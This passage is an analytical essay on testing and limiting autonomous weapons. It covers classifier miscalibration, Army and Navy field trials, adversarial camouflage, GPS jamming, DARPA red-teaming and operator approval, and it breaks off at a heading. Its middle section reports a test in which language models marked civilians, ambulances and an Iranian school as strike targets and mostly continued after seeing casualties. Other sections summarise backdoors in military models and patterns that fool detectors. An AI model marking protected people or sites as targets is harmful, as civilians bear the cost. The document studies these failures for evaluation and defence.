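A much smaller change in conditions can be enough to make a learned classifier fail. In 2021 the American news site Defense One reported on a talk in which Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recognition program. Its engineers first gave it images from a sensor looking at a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then images from another sensor looking at several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set, the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its own confidence was about 90%.

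For an autonomous weapon, the network's misplaced confidence is more dangerous than its low accuracy. The example drone holds fire when a score falls below its threshold, but ordinary training does not ensure that scores drop in unfamiliar scenes. If mistaken identifications also score 0.9, a threshold of 0.85 will not stop any of them.

Testers can check the scores by collecting all the objects that scored about 0.9 and counting how many were targets. If about 90% were, engineers call the scores calibrated. In Simpson's example, only about 25 in 100 answers were correct at a score that should have meant 90. The check is worth doing, but it has the same limitation as a failure rate, because scores that are calibrated for oblique images may be badly calibrated for overhead ones.

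Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and overhead images would probably have helped. It is hard to conclude anything more exact from his account, because the second trial changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, and any of these could have caused most of the drop in accuracy. "Right 25% of the time" could also mean either that the program found a quarter of the missiles or that a quarter of the objects it marked were missiles. For a weapon, the first would mean many missed targets and the second many attacks on the wrong objects.

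### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent American trials have mostly exposed more basic problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled in a US Navy test off California, and that a second boat ran into it while officials tried to fix the software. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats had failed in another Navy exercise. Their software had rejected its instructions and stopped them as a precaution, which left them drifting in the way of other vessels. Stopping can be dangerous in a crowded formation, even though it may be the safe response for one boat on an empty test range.

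The US Army held a much larger trial, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. About 10,000 participants tried out more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to the US military announcement *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (DVIDS). An American regiment played the enemy. In *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (Hürriyet Daily News), the British brigadier Karen Peek said that an opponent free to act made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

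The Wall Street Journal's October 2026 account of the exercise describes equipment failing in the heat. According to 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's article, temperatures were near 43°C and servers overheated. Batteries ran down and would not recharge, and flight times fell by half. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett was supposed to keep a drone made by the defence company Anduril circling overhead, but the heat forced it to land. He said that a gust of wind could blow a drone into a hillside, and drones lost their signal behind the peaks. Another drone took ten minutes to get into the air after a long wait for its batteries, while Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of similar size in less than a minute.

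Fakti.bg's *WSJ*, a Bulgarian account of the same exercise, reports that soldiers also changed the conditions by leaving some batteries and transport cases behind, because the equipment was too heavy to carry to their observation positions. One of the drone kits weighed about 13.6 kilograms. The drones did not always reach their advertised range, partly because of wind, terrain, radio interference and airspace restrictions. A manufacturer can measure range accurately without accounting for any of these factors.

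These results do not show how often a drone would attack the wrong thing. According to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, another summary of the Journal's report, soldiers flew the drones for limited periods and did not make full use of their autonomous functions or AI tools. The exercise therefore produced little evidence about control software. A careless reader of such a trial could even conclude that the software had improved. If the example drone's flight time fell by half, it would meet about 50 objects per mission instead of 100, and its average number of wrong attacks would fall from 0.95 to 0.475 without any improvement in the classifier.

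Heat could also affect classification. A thermal camera picks out a vehicle partly because its engine is warmer than the surroundings, and this contrast shrinks when the sun has heated the rocks and sand. A classifier that relies on the contrast might miss tanks in the desert or mistake other warm objects for them, and a month of error-free missions over cool farmland would not show which mistake to expect.

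The Army can fairly reply that it holds such exercises to find faults. Alex Miller, the chief technology officer for the Army's chief of staff, said this one let it check companies' claims about their products, according to Sky News Arabia. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division took part, conceded that not everything in the Army's new command network had worked all the time, but said the network had improved markedly since earlier tests, according to Geekweek's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*. Some equipment did well, including a Shadow drone that kept its connection while the opposing force tried to disrupt its frequencies, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

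A trial that exposes faults is more useful than one in mild weather that finds none, if officials revise the failure rates they expect. They would be wrong to dismiss the July results as bad luck with the weather, because US forces have often fought in places just as hot.

### General-purpose AI models and a school in Iran

The drone's classifier has one narrow task, but armed forces have also begun to use general-purpose AI models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that language models helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues that their adoption has far outpaced testing for real-world use. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published in November 2026 by the San Francisco evaluation company Vals AI, tests how such models respond to requests for targets.

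Researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In the first of three settings, the models had to mark targets in drone images. The researchers built a three-dimensional battlefield resembling eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and placed nearly 200 camera views in it. The second setting was a long survey in which the models reported whether people were visible in drone images. Simulated strikes followed reports that people were visible, and the models received images of the result. The third setting used real satellite images of Minab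 in southern Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex.

On the drone images, Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79% of responses, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account of the study. Many scenes contained real military targets, so these are not error rates, but models also often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene. In the survey, most models continued after seeing casualties. The rates also changed with how the researchers framed the request.

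The Minab test is easier to interpret because the researchers knew which building was the school. A US strike hit it on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the test images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and the military compound. Models had to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, and some requests limited them to three targets. The researchers counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline, so a loosely drawn box around the compound might also count if it covered the school.

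Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials (69%), more often than any other model, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. With only 32 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 50% to 84%.

Even a 50% rate would be far too high for any use in targeting, so a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion about this school. The figure is much harder to apply to other schools, because every trial showed the same site. Running 32 trials on one school is little better than running one for estimating how often the model marks schools in general. The example drone's testers had the same problem when they flew it repeatedly past one make of tractor.

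OpenAI's models did not mark the school once in 32 trials each. For any one of them, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 9%.

The zero also has two possible explanations, because a model may have recognised the school and left it alone or may have declined to mark targets at all. Two other results suggest that refusal explains at least part of it. Albeu reports that GPT-6 Astra marked a target of any kind in only 6% of the drone responses, and NDTV reports that three OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times out of 32 when the satellite request was framed differently. The framing should have made no difference if the models had reliably identified the building as a protected school and applied that judgement every time. But it may have changed what they treated as an acceptable answer, so the higher counts don't prove that they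 had failed to recognise the school.

A better count would separate refusals from answers. If a model declined 30 of the 32 requests and marked only military buildings in the other two, it would have 0 wrong marks in 32, but only two trials would have tested whether it could tell a school from a barracks. Two trials without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 78%.

Refusals are a poor basis for claims about reliability, because developers can change them through training without making a model any better at recognising buildings. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 92%, according to NDTV, while xAI's Grok models fell from 44% to 13% over the same period. Vals links Anthropic's change to the company's January 2026 revision of its "constitution", which sets out how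 Claude should behave. The timing fits but does not establish that the revision was the cause. Whatever the cause, tests of the earlier Claude model would have badly misled a buyer about the later one.

Anthropic told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do such things. It also said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the study assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses in the study, and both companies said they were developing more safeguards. Google said it had not designed its models for such purposes and prohibits their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. NDTV reports that xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg. A Pentagon official declined to comment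 on the study but said the department rigorously verifies its intelligence.

Vals AI acknowledges that its study tested no weapon and did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether attacks on those targets would be lawful, or how the models would perform within actual US military procedures. Most of the drone scenes used generated images. The researchers had no access to the model versions that companies adapt for governments, and they left out the legal checks and human oversight that surround a real strike. The 69% is therefore not an estimate of how often a military system would attack a school, but it does contradict any general claim that a capable model will recognise a school when it has a recent satellite image.

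General-purpose models are also too slow and need too much computing power to guide most drones in real time. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the researchers see a more immediate risk in using these models to label large amounts of combat video as training data for autonomous targeting systems. This could affect the example drone even if it never ran a general-purpose model itself. If such a model labelled some ambulances as armoured vehicles, the drone could learn to attack them. If the same model also labelled the test images, the testers would count those attacks as correct.

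## Testing against an enemy who looks for failures

Heat in the Mojave and soft ground in Lebanon caused failures by chance. An enemy can cause failures deliberately by finding out which conditions defeat a weapon and then creating them. Trials in ordinary encounters can't establish an upper limit on how often a weapon will fail against such an enemy.

Suppose engineers have improved the example drone until it wrongly attacks other vehicles only when a certain pattern of mud and shadow covers their roofs. The pattern occurs by chance in 1 in 10,000 encounters with other objects, so the drone barely meets its requirement. An enemy who discovers the pattern could paint it on enough vehicles to make it appear in one encounter in ten. The rate of wrong attacks would then rise to about 10% without any change to the software, and an average mission would include 9.5 of them instead of about 0.01.

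The failure rate under attack is roughly

*a* × *w*,

where *a* is the share of encounters that the enemy can manipulate and *w* is the chance that the drone makes a mistake in a manipulated encounter. Here *a* is 1/10 and *w* is 1. Ordinary trials measure neither, because *a* depends on the enemy's resources and *w* on how good a weakness the enemy has found.

More trials of the same kind would not help much. If the pattern occurred by chance in 1 in 100,000 encounters, testers would have a 74% chance of never seeing it in the 29,956 failure-free encounters they need. Rarity limits the harm a weakness does in ordinary use, but it offers no protection once an enemy can reproduce the pattern at will.

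### What an enemy can act on

An enemy usually wants the drone to miss real tanks. But an attack on the wrong target can also help the enemy, since it wastes a munition and may destroy one of the launching side's own vehicles or kill civilians.

| What the enemy acts on | How the drone may miss its target | How it may attack the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Camouflage lowers a tank's score | A decoy or misleading pattern raises another object's score |
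| Sensors and navigation | Jamming or glare blinds a receiver or camera | False position signals move the permitted area over a town |
| Training data and supply chain | Altered images train the network to ignore a type of tank | Altered labels train it to accept ambulances as tanks |
| Communications | A jammed link keeps new target information from the drone | A jammed link keeps the operator from calling off a mistaken attack |

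Some of these attacks begin long before the battle. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Bastian (2025) identifies eight points at which an enemy could attack a military AI system, including the scenery that sensors film for training, the stored images and the trained model. An enemy with access to the model could plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen marking appears. Ordinary trials would almost never include that marking.

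Removing a drone's data link protects it from link jamming, but also prevents a person from checking its decisions. In January 2026 a Swedish drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, a pilot stood by with a continuous connection but did not intervene. Without that connection, the pilot would have had difficulty stopping the drone.

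Attacks on decoys are difficult to classify as failures. Drones running software from the American company Auterion destroyed three inflatable tanks in a Florida test, according to RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report. The testers wanted the drones to hit the tanks, but an enemy could use similar ones as decoys. If the example drone attacks a decoy in an empty field, its owner loses a munition. If the enemy has put the decoy beside a block of flats, the attack may kill people even though the software matched the object to its target profile as designed.

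### Patterns that mislead classifiers

Researchers use computers to design patterns that mislead detectors, which are neural networks that find and label objects in an image. They repeatedly adjust a pattern's colours to lower a detector's score for the object. They then check whether the pattern also works on other detectors, since an enemy will rarely have a copy of the weapon's software.

In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing in camouflage-like colours to hide people from detectors. In digital tests, one pattern hid the person from the detector it was designed for in 93% of cases, and from seven others in 40% to 96% of cases. A pattern designed for a different detector hid the person from that detector in 67% of cases, and from the others in 14% to 79%. They also printed the first pattern on a shirt and trousers and used a drone to film someone wearing them. They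 report that the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed, but successive frames of one person are far from independent trials.

Vehicles are closer to the example drone's targets. In the physical tests in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), printed film on a 1:18 scale model car defeated three groups of detectors in 66%, 73% and 71% of attempts. The pattern had done better in simulation, and the paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the real ones. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found a similar drop in effectiveness in synthetic aerial images, where unrestricted patterns worked very well and practical ones less well. Distance also limits these attacks. The printed patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection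 Models* (2026) worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, much closer than a drone's camera would usually be.

Complete products may also resist patterns that fool a detector on its own. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published methods of hiding road signs on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%. But one attack worked every time against one car function. A buyer who relied on the low average would badly underestimate the risk from an enemy who used that attack.

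Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. Once the software recognises a sign, the sign stays in its memory until the car has passed. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the software at every moment when it could recognise the sign, while an attacker who uses a fake sign has to fool it only once.

A drone with the same design would be hard to hide from but easy to trick into attacking the wrong object. Suppose it classifies each object 20 times and attacks if any one score is high enough. If the classifications are independent, camouflage that works 90% of the time would hide a tank from all 20 only about 12% of the time. A pattern that makes a tractor look like a tank just 10% of the time would cause an attack in 88% of cases. If the drone instead needed 15 high scores out of 20, the tractor would be almost certainly safe, but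 the camouflage would nearly always hide the tank. Classifications of consecutive images are not independent, so the actual differences would be smaller. A tester still has to try both hiding real targets and creating false ones, because a design that resists one may be weak against the other.

Researchers at RAND conclude that attacks using computed patterns to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implies, because they require a lot of knowledge about the system and are hard to carry out. Ordinary deception is often cheaper and works better. Combining different types of sensor can reduce the risk further.

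### Marines in a cardboard box

A DARPA exercise with US Marines supports RAND's point about ordinary deception. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a robot whose system was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of himself. The system did not detect any of them.

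Eight Marines is a small sample, but if the system had had an independent 50% chance of detecting each one, all eight would have got through in only 1 of 256 attempts on average. The training data had included only people walking. DARPA told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that this was an early prototype, and that the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment. Scharre himself said the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. The exercise is better evidence of how fast a few people with no special equipment can find a weakness. It tested only whether the system missed people, not whether the Marines could make it raise a false alarm.

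Russian troops have tried a similar approach, painting military vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones, as described in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026). Todd Humphreys of the laboratory explained that a striped vehicle no longer resembles the classifier's training images. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until engineers retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles. They would then need to check that drones using the new version do not attack striped objects that are not military vehicles.

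### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has provided figures on how quickly a weapon can lose accuracy against an enemy who adapts. Excalibur is an artillery shell that uses GPS and motion sensors to steer towards coordinates the crew enters. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes trials of one version in Arizona in early 2014. The shell was 97% reliable, above the required 90%, and met the required accuracy of 10 metres with or without GPS jamming.

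More than half of Ukraine's Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than one in ten did, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained. The New York Times, as cited by Kyiv Post, put the hit rate at 55% in January and 6% in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells.

The assessments attributed the fall to Russian jamming, but they also warned that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many of the impacts went unobserved. Kyiv Post suggests that inaccurate target coordinates or skipped preparations may have contributed. The Arizona results are not directly comparable, because reliability and hit rate are different measures and Ukraine may have received another version of the shell. Still, poor record-keeping alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold fall. American testers chose the jamming used in Arizona, whereas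 Russian operators could keep adjusting theirs until it worked.

The success rate of JDAM, a guidance kit for ordinary bombs, declined less steadily. Ukraine received the kits in February 2023, and within weeks the success rate dropped, with bombs missing by 20 metres to 1.2 kilometres. Improved kits came in May, Russia increased its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached a low in July. It was above 60% for much of the year, so an annual average would have hidden the weeks when the bomb was least reliable. The smaller GBU-39 bomb, which first arrived that November, hit nearly 90% of the time.

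A lost GPS signal alone probably doesn't explain the longest JDAM misses, which exceed a kilometre. Without GPS, the bomb relies on its motion sensors, and US Air Force figures quoted by Kyiv Post suggest that half of such bombs should still land within 30 metres. The bombs that missed by more than a kilometre may have used a false position signal or received bad data from the aircraft, though the published accounts do not identify the cause. For an autonomous drone, a false position is more dangerous than a lost signal, because a drone that detects the loss can hold fire, while one that accepts the false position may attack whatever it finds in the wrong place.

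Defensive weapons also lose effectiveness. *Iskander*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian Iskander missiles in areas with Patriot batteries dropped to 15% in 2024. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, told the New York Times that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. An enemy like Russia might already have changed the conditions by the end of the example drone's month of test flights.

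### How red teams test a weapon

A red team imitates an enemy's attacks on a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before the enemy does. In March 2025 Bastian told potential contractors that operational red-teaming of military AI did not exist. His SABER programme is meant to create it, with one series of exercises for an autonomous ground vehicle and another for a drone.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out in advance what the red team may know and do. Each exercise is to last at least seven days, and there are several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to very little. The red team may use printed patterns, electronic attacks on sensors and altered training data. It may not use techniques classified above Secret or launch cyber-attacks on the command network,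 though a real enemy would not observe these limits.

Each series lasts nine months, with experiments after months 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the red team can improve its methods between rounds. The red team's score combines the damage it does with the time and money it needs. For example, if a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 5 km/h under attack, the damage figure is 5/20, or 0.25. A lower figure means a more effective attack. The score includes time and cost because a weakness that two soldiers can exploit in an afternoon is more urgent than one that takes a laboratory a year.

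The main measure is average speed in the ground exercise and failed missions in the drone exercise. A drone that bombed a bus could therefore count the same as one that flew home, so testers of the example drone would need to count unintended engagements separately.

One round of testing can also make a repair look better than it is. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), a pattern designed to fool an infrared detector succeeded 86% of the time. After the researchers retrained the detector on images containing such patterns, the rate fell to 28%, but it rose to 37% when they redesigned the pattern for the retrained detector. Retraining had helped, but a tester who stopped at 28% would have underestimated the detector's remaining weakness by about a quarter.

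When a red team finds no weakness, this shows only that those testers did not find one with the time and access they had. The formula for failure-free trials cannot give a failure rate here, because the team's attacks are not a random sample of those an enemy would try.

Two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds six weaknesses and the other finds five, with three in common. The second team found half of the first team's list, so its five may be half of all the weaknesses, which would make ten. Together the teams have found eight, leaving about two. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate.

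DARPA's SABER program may eventually provide better evidence about complete systems. *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". Kitware (2026) announced only in May that it had won a two-year contract, which includes field tests.

### What certified robustness proves

Engineers can sometimes prove that no attack of a certain kind will work. *CertMask* (2025) explains that certified defences guarantee that a model's prediction will stay the same however an attacker alters the input within a defined range, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

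A related method detects printed patches up to a chosen size. The software makes many copies of an image and blanks out a different area in each, so that at least one blank area covers the whole patch wherever it is. It then classifies the original and all the copies. Suppose the software classifies every copy of a clean picture of a tractor as "tractor", and an enemy then adds a patch. The copy with the patch blanked out is identical to the matching copy of the clean picture, so the software still classifies it as "tractor". If the patch has changed the answer for the full image to "tank", the two answers disagree and the drone can hold fire.

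The proof covers every patch within the size limit, including patterns nobody has invented yet. But it works only for pictures whose copies are all classified correctly when no patch is present. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to cover some of the pictures that earlier methods could not certify because the classifier got them wrong or gave different answers for different copies. A stable answer can also be wrong, as when the drone classifies a combine harvester as a tank in every copy.

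The range of patches a certified defence covers is a practical problem. *CertMask* leaves patches of unknown size to future work. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared nine defences without proofs and two certified ones against up to three patches. One certified defence needed exponentially more computation as the number of patches grew, and some of the defences without proofs performed better. *IPG* (2025) calls comprehensive protection against patches "an elusive goal".

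Real deception often takes forms other than a small patch. Stripes cover a whole vehicle, so blanking them out would blank out the vehicle too. A cardboard box hides nearly everything that identifies a Marine as a person. A false satellite signal leaves the camera image unchanged. To certify the drone against such tricks, engineers would need a mathematical description of everything a resourceful enemy might do, which is even harder to write than a definition of a tank in pixels.

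### How deceiving software differs from deceiving crews

Enemies deceive human crews and conventional weapons too, and Excalibur and JDAM missed targets that people had chosen, so it would be unreasonable to reject the example drone just because someone can fool it. A comparison with human crews should therefore include decoys and painted vehicles, and the results may differ by trick. Scharre wrote that a human would easily have seen through the Marines' disguises, but a thermal camera may expose a cold decoy that fools a person.

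The comparison should also include how failures spread. Suppose 100 crews meet a decoy that has a 5% chance of fooling each of them independently. On average it will fool five, and rarely more than ten. Suppose instead that 100 drones run the same software, and there is a 5% chance that the decoy exploits a flaw in it. The average is again five, but the decoy will usually fool either none of the drones or all 100. This example somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because crews with the same training can share blind spots. But shared software is already common. RTVI reports that Auterion's customers include at least seven armed forces and that, according to its chief executive, drones with its technology have made about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. He says a person must currently confirm any target the AI selects.

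The harm from a shared flaw depends on how long the enemy can exploit it. If a trick causes one extra wrong attack per mission, and engineers take two weeks to deliver a fix, a fleet that keeps flying 50 missions a day will make 700 extra wrong attacks. Grounding the fleet after one day would limit the number to about 50. Crews can warn each other about a decoy by radio the same evening, while a classifier may need new images and retraining. Once the fix is ready, though, one update can correct every drone, whereas crews have to learn the lesson one by one.

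Testers can measure this response time, which is relevant to the US directive's requirement that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. During an exercise, the red team could introduce a new decoy without telling the operators, then record how long the operators take to notice that their weapons are attacking it, stop the missions and install a working fix. The delay may be especially long for a drone without a data link, because its operators may not learn what it attacked until someone inspects the wreckage.

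## Limits on use and human supervision when failures cannot be ruled out

A drone may still make too many wrong attacks after all the testing and retraining its commanders can afford. They can reduce the harm without changing the software, either by sending the drone only where there is little it could hit by mistake or by having a person check its attacks.

### An almost empty valley

The commanders of the example drone accept a wrong attack on at most one mission in 100. Over farmland, where the drone meets 95 other objects per mission, it can therefore make no more than about 1 wrong attack in 9,500 encounters with them. Suppose the commanders use it only in a valley that civilians have left, where it meets the same five armoured vehicles but just 2 other objects. The requirement is then

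1 − (1 − p)² ≤ 0.01,

so p can be as high as about 1 in 200.

The current drone makes 1 wrong attack in 100 such encounters, so about 2% of its missions in the valley would still go wrong. But its makers now have to halve the error rate instead of cutting it by a factor of 100. The stricter threshold described earlier, which gives 1 wrong attack in 1,000 encounters, would be more than enough if the commanders can accept missing one tank in five. Testing also becomes much easier, because showing an error rate of 1 in 200 or lower takes 598 independent encounters without a wrong attack, compared with 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

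All this depends on the valley staying empty. Suppose that on 1 mission in 50, families have come back to their farms and the drone meets 95 other objects. Even with an error rate of 1 in 200, the drone has a 38% chance of making a wrong attack on such a mission, and the share of all missions with a wrong attack rises from 1% to 1.7%. The commander's information about who is in the valley therefore matters as much as the test results, and perhaps nobody has checked it as carefully.

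A time limit helps because that information goes out of date. If one lorry or tractor enters the valley every hour, the drone encounters 2 on a two-hour mission and 8 on an eight-hour mission, which tightens the required rate to about 1 in 800. A limit on the number of attacks helps even if the testers badly underestimated the drone's failure rate, because a drone carrying only two munitions cannot make more than two wrong attacks on a mission.

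The ICRC (2026) wants a new treaty to make such limits compulsory. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, scale and area. Armed forces could use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and under supervisors able to intervene in time. These rules would forbid the farmland mission. They would allow the valley mission only if the 2 other objects were also military, such as army lorries.

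A military objection is that an enemy who knows the rules will park its tanks in villages. Commanders would then have to send crews or other weapons after those tanks, or leave them alone.

### Guns that defend ships

Navies have used narrowly limited autonomous weapons for decades. The American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, fires 75 rounds a second at missiles that have got past a ship's other defences. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits the operator can adjust. Depending on the setting, the gun then either recommends firing or fires by itself when the object is about 2 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in under seven seconds, which leaves little time for a person to examine each target, so the crew's main decision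 is when to switch on the automatic mode.

Very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at that speed, and the gun's short range limits what else it can hit. The ICRC reports that many of today's autonomous weapons are also fixed in place, and that almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The US directive exempts some defensive systems of this kind from senior review.

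Phalanx guns have still killed people. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again as the wreckage fell. Some rounds struck another American ship and killed an officer. In 1994 a Taiwanese frigate's Phalanx shot down a Learjet towing a target, killing all four people on board. Investigators blamed a series of human errors.

Weapons can also interfere with each other in ways their designers did not foresee, which is one reason the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate locked on to the chaff, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt.

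Navies have kept the guns anyway, probably because a single missile can kill dozens of sailors. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 of its crew. The ship's Phalanx was on standby because nobody had expected an attack. It also matters that a malfunction mostly endangers the crews the guns protect and others working near them, while families driving past the example drone's targets are put at risk without any such protection. The guns' long service does not establish their failure rate, since that would require a count of all the objects they tracked and did not fire at.

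### The 2007 accident in South Africa

Rules about where a weapon may fire are no help if a broken part lets it fire elsewhere. On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were training with eight Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, defence minister Lekota (2007) described the exercise to parliament days later. The guns stood 20 metres apart, facing the same way, and the crews were to hit only ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim a gun and then clamp its barrels in position. Two days earlier, another battery had completed the same exercise, and all eight guns had successfully fired 500 to 800 rounds each.

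The gun at the right-hand end of the row jammed, and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left along the row and fired a burst. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

In January 2008, a military board of inquiry concluded that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault. According to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), the board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. It also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

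*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out software and human negligence. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the air defence artillery, disagreed. He said the available information suggested that the crew's gun lacked end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its power if it starts to. Before the inquiry reported, he told ITWeb that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. He suspected failures in the software as well as missing safeguards.

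Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute, because the government withheld the inquiry's full report. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician was still demanding that Lekota's successor release it. The evidence for the mechanical explanation is stronger, since investigators found the same damage in about a fifth of the guns. But a broken gearbox connection does not explain why nothing stopped the gun from turning towards the other crews, so Young's question about the end-stops is still a good one.

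Since the gun was in manual mode, the accident is poor evidence about software that selects targets, but it is a better argument for physical limits. A drone with only enough fuel to fly 20 kilometres will not reach a town 50 kilometres away, even if its navigation and its control software both fail.

### An operator who approves each attack

Commanders can also require an operator to look at each target and approve the attack. If the operator catches 90% of each kind of error the drone makes, the failure rate falls from 1 in 100 encounters with other objects to 1 in 1,000.

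Operators are unlikely to catch every kind of error equally well, because they often see the same picture as the software. Suppose half of the drone's errors also look right to the operator, such as a combine harvester that really does resemble a tank from that angle. The operator catches only 10% of these but 99% of the rest. The share that gets through is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455,

so the failure rate falls only about 2.2-fold.

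More practice at spotting obvious errors would hardly help, because an operator who caught all of them would still miss 45% of the drone's errors. Raising the catch rate for convincing errors from 10% to 50% would cut failures almost fourfold. To catch more of these, the operator probably needs different information, such as a second camera angle or a call to someone who knows the farm.

The operator and the valley can be combined. If the drone's encounters are independent, the share of missions with at least one wrong attack is as follows:

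| Other objects per mission | No operator | Operator misses convincing errors | Operator catches 90% of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 62% | 35% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Over farmland, the drone stays far above the 1% limit even with the better operator, while in the valley it just meets the limit with the weaker one. Operators also reject real targets, and one who turns down 5% of the real tanks prevents about one correct attack every four missions. The drone also needs a working data link, which an enemy can jam. If it attacks without approval whenever the link fails, the operator provides no protection on those missions.

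### Why people approve bad recommendations

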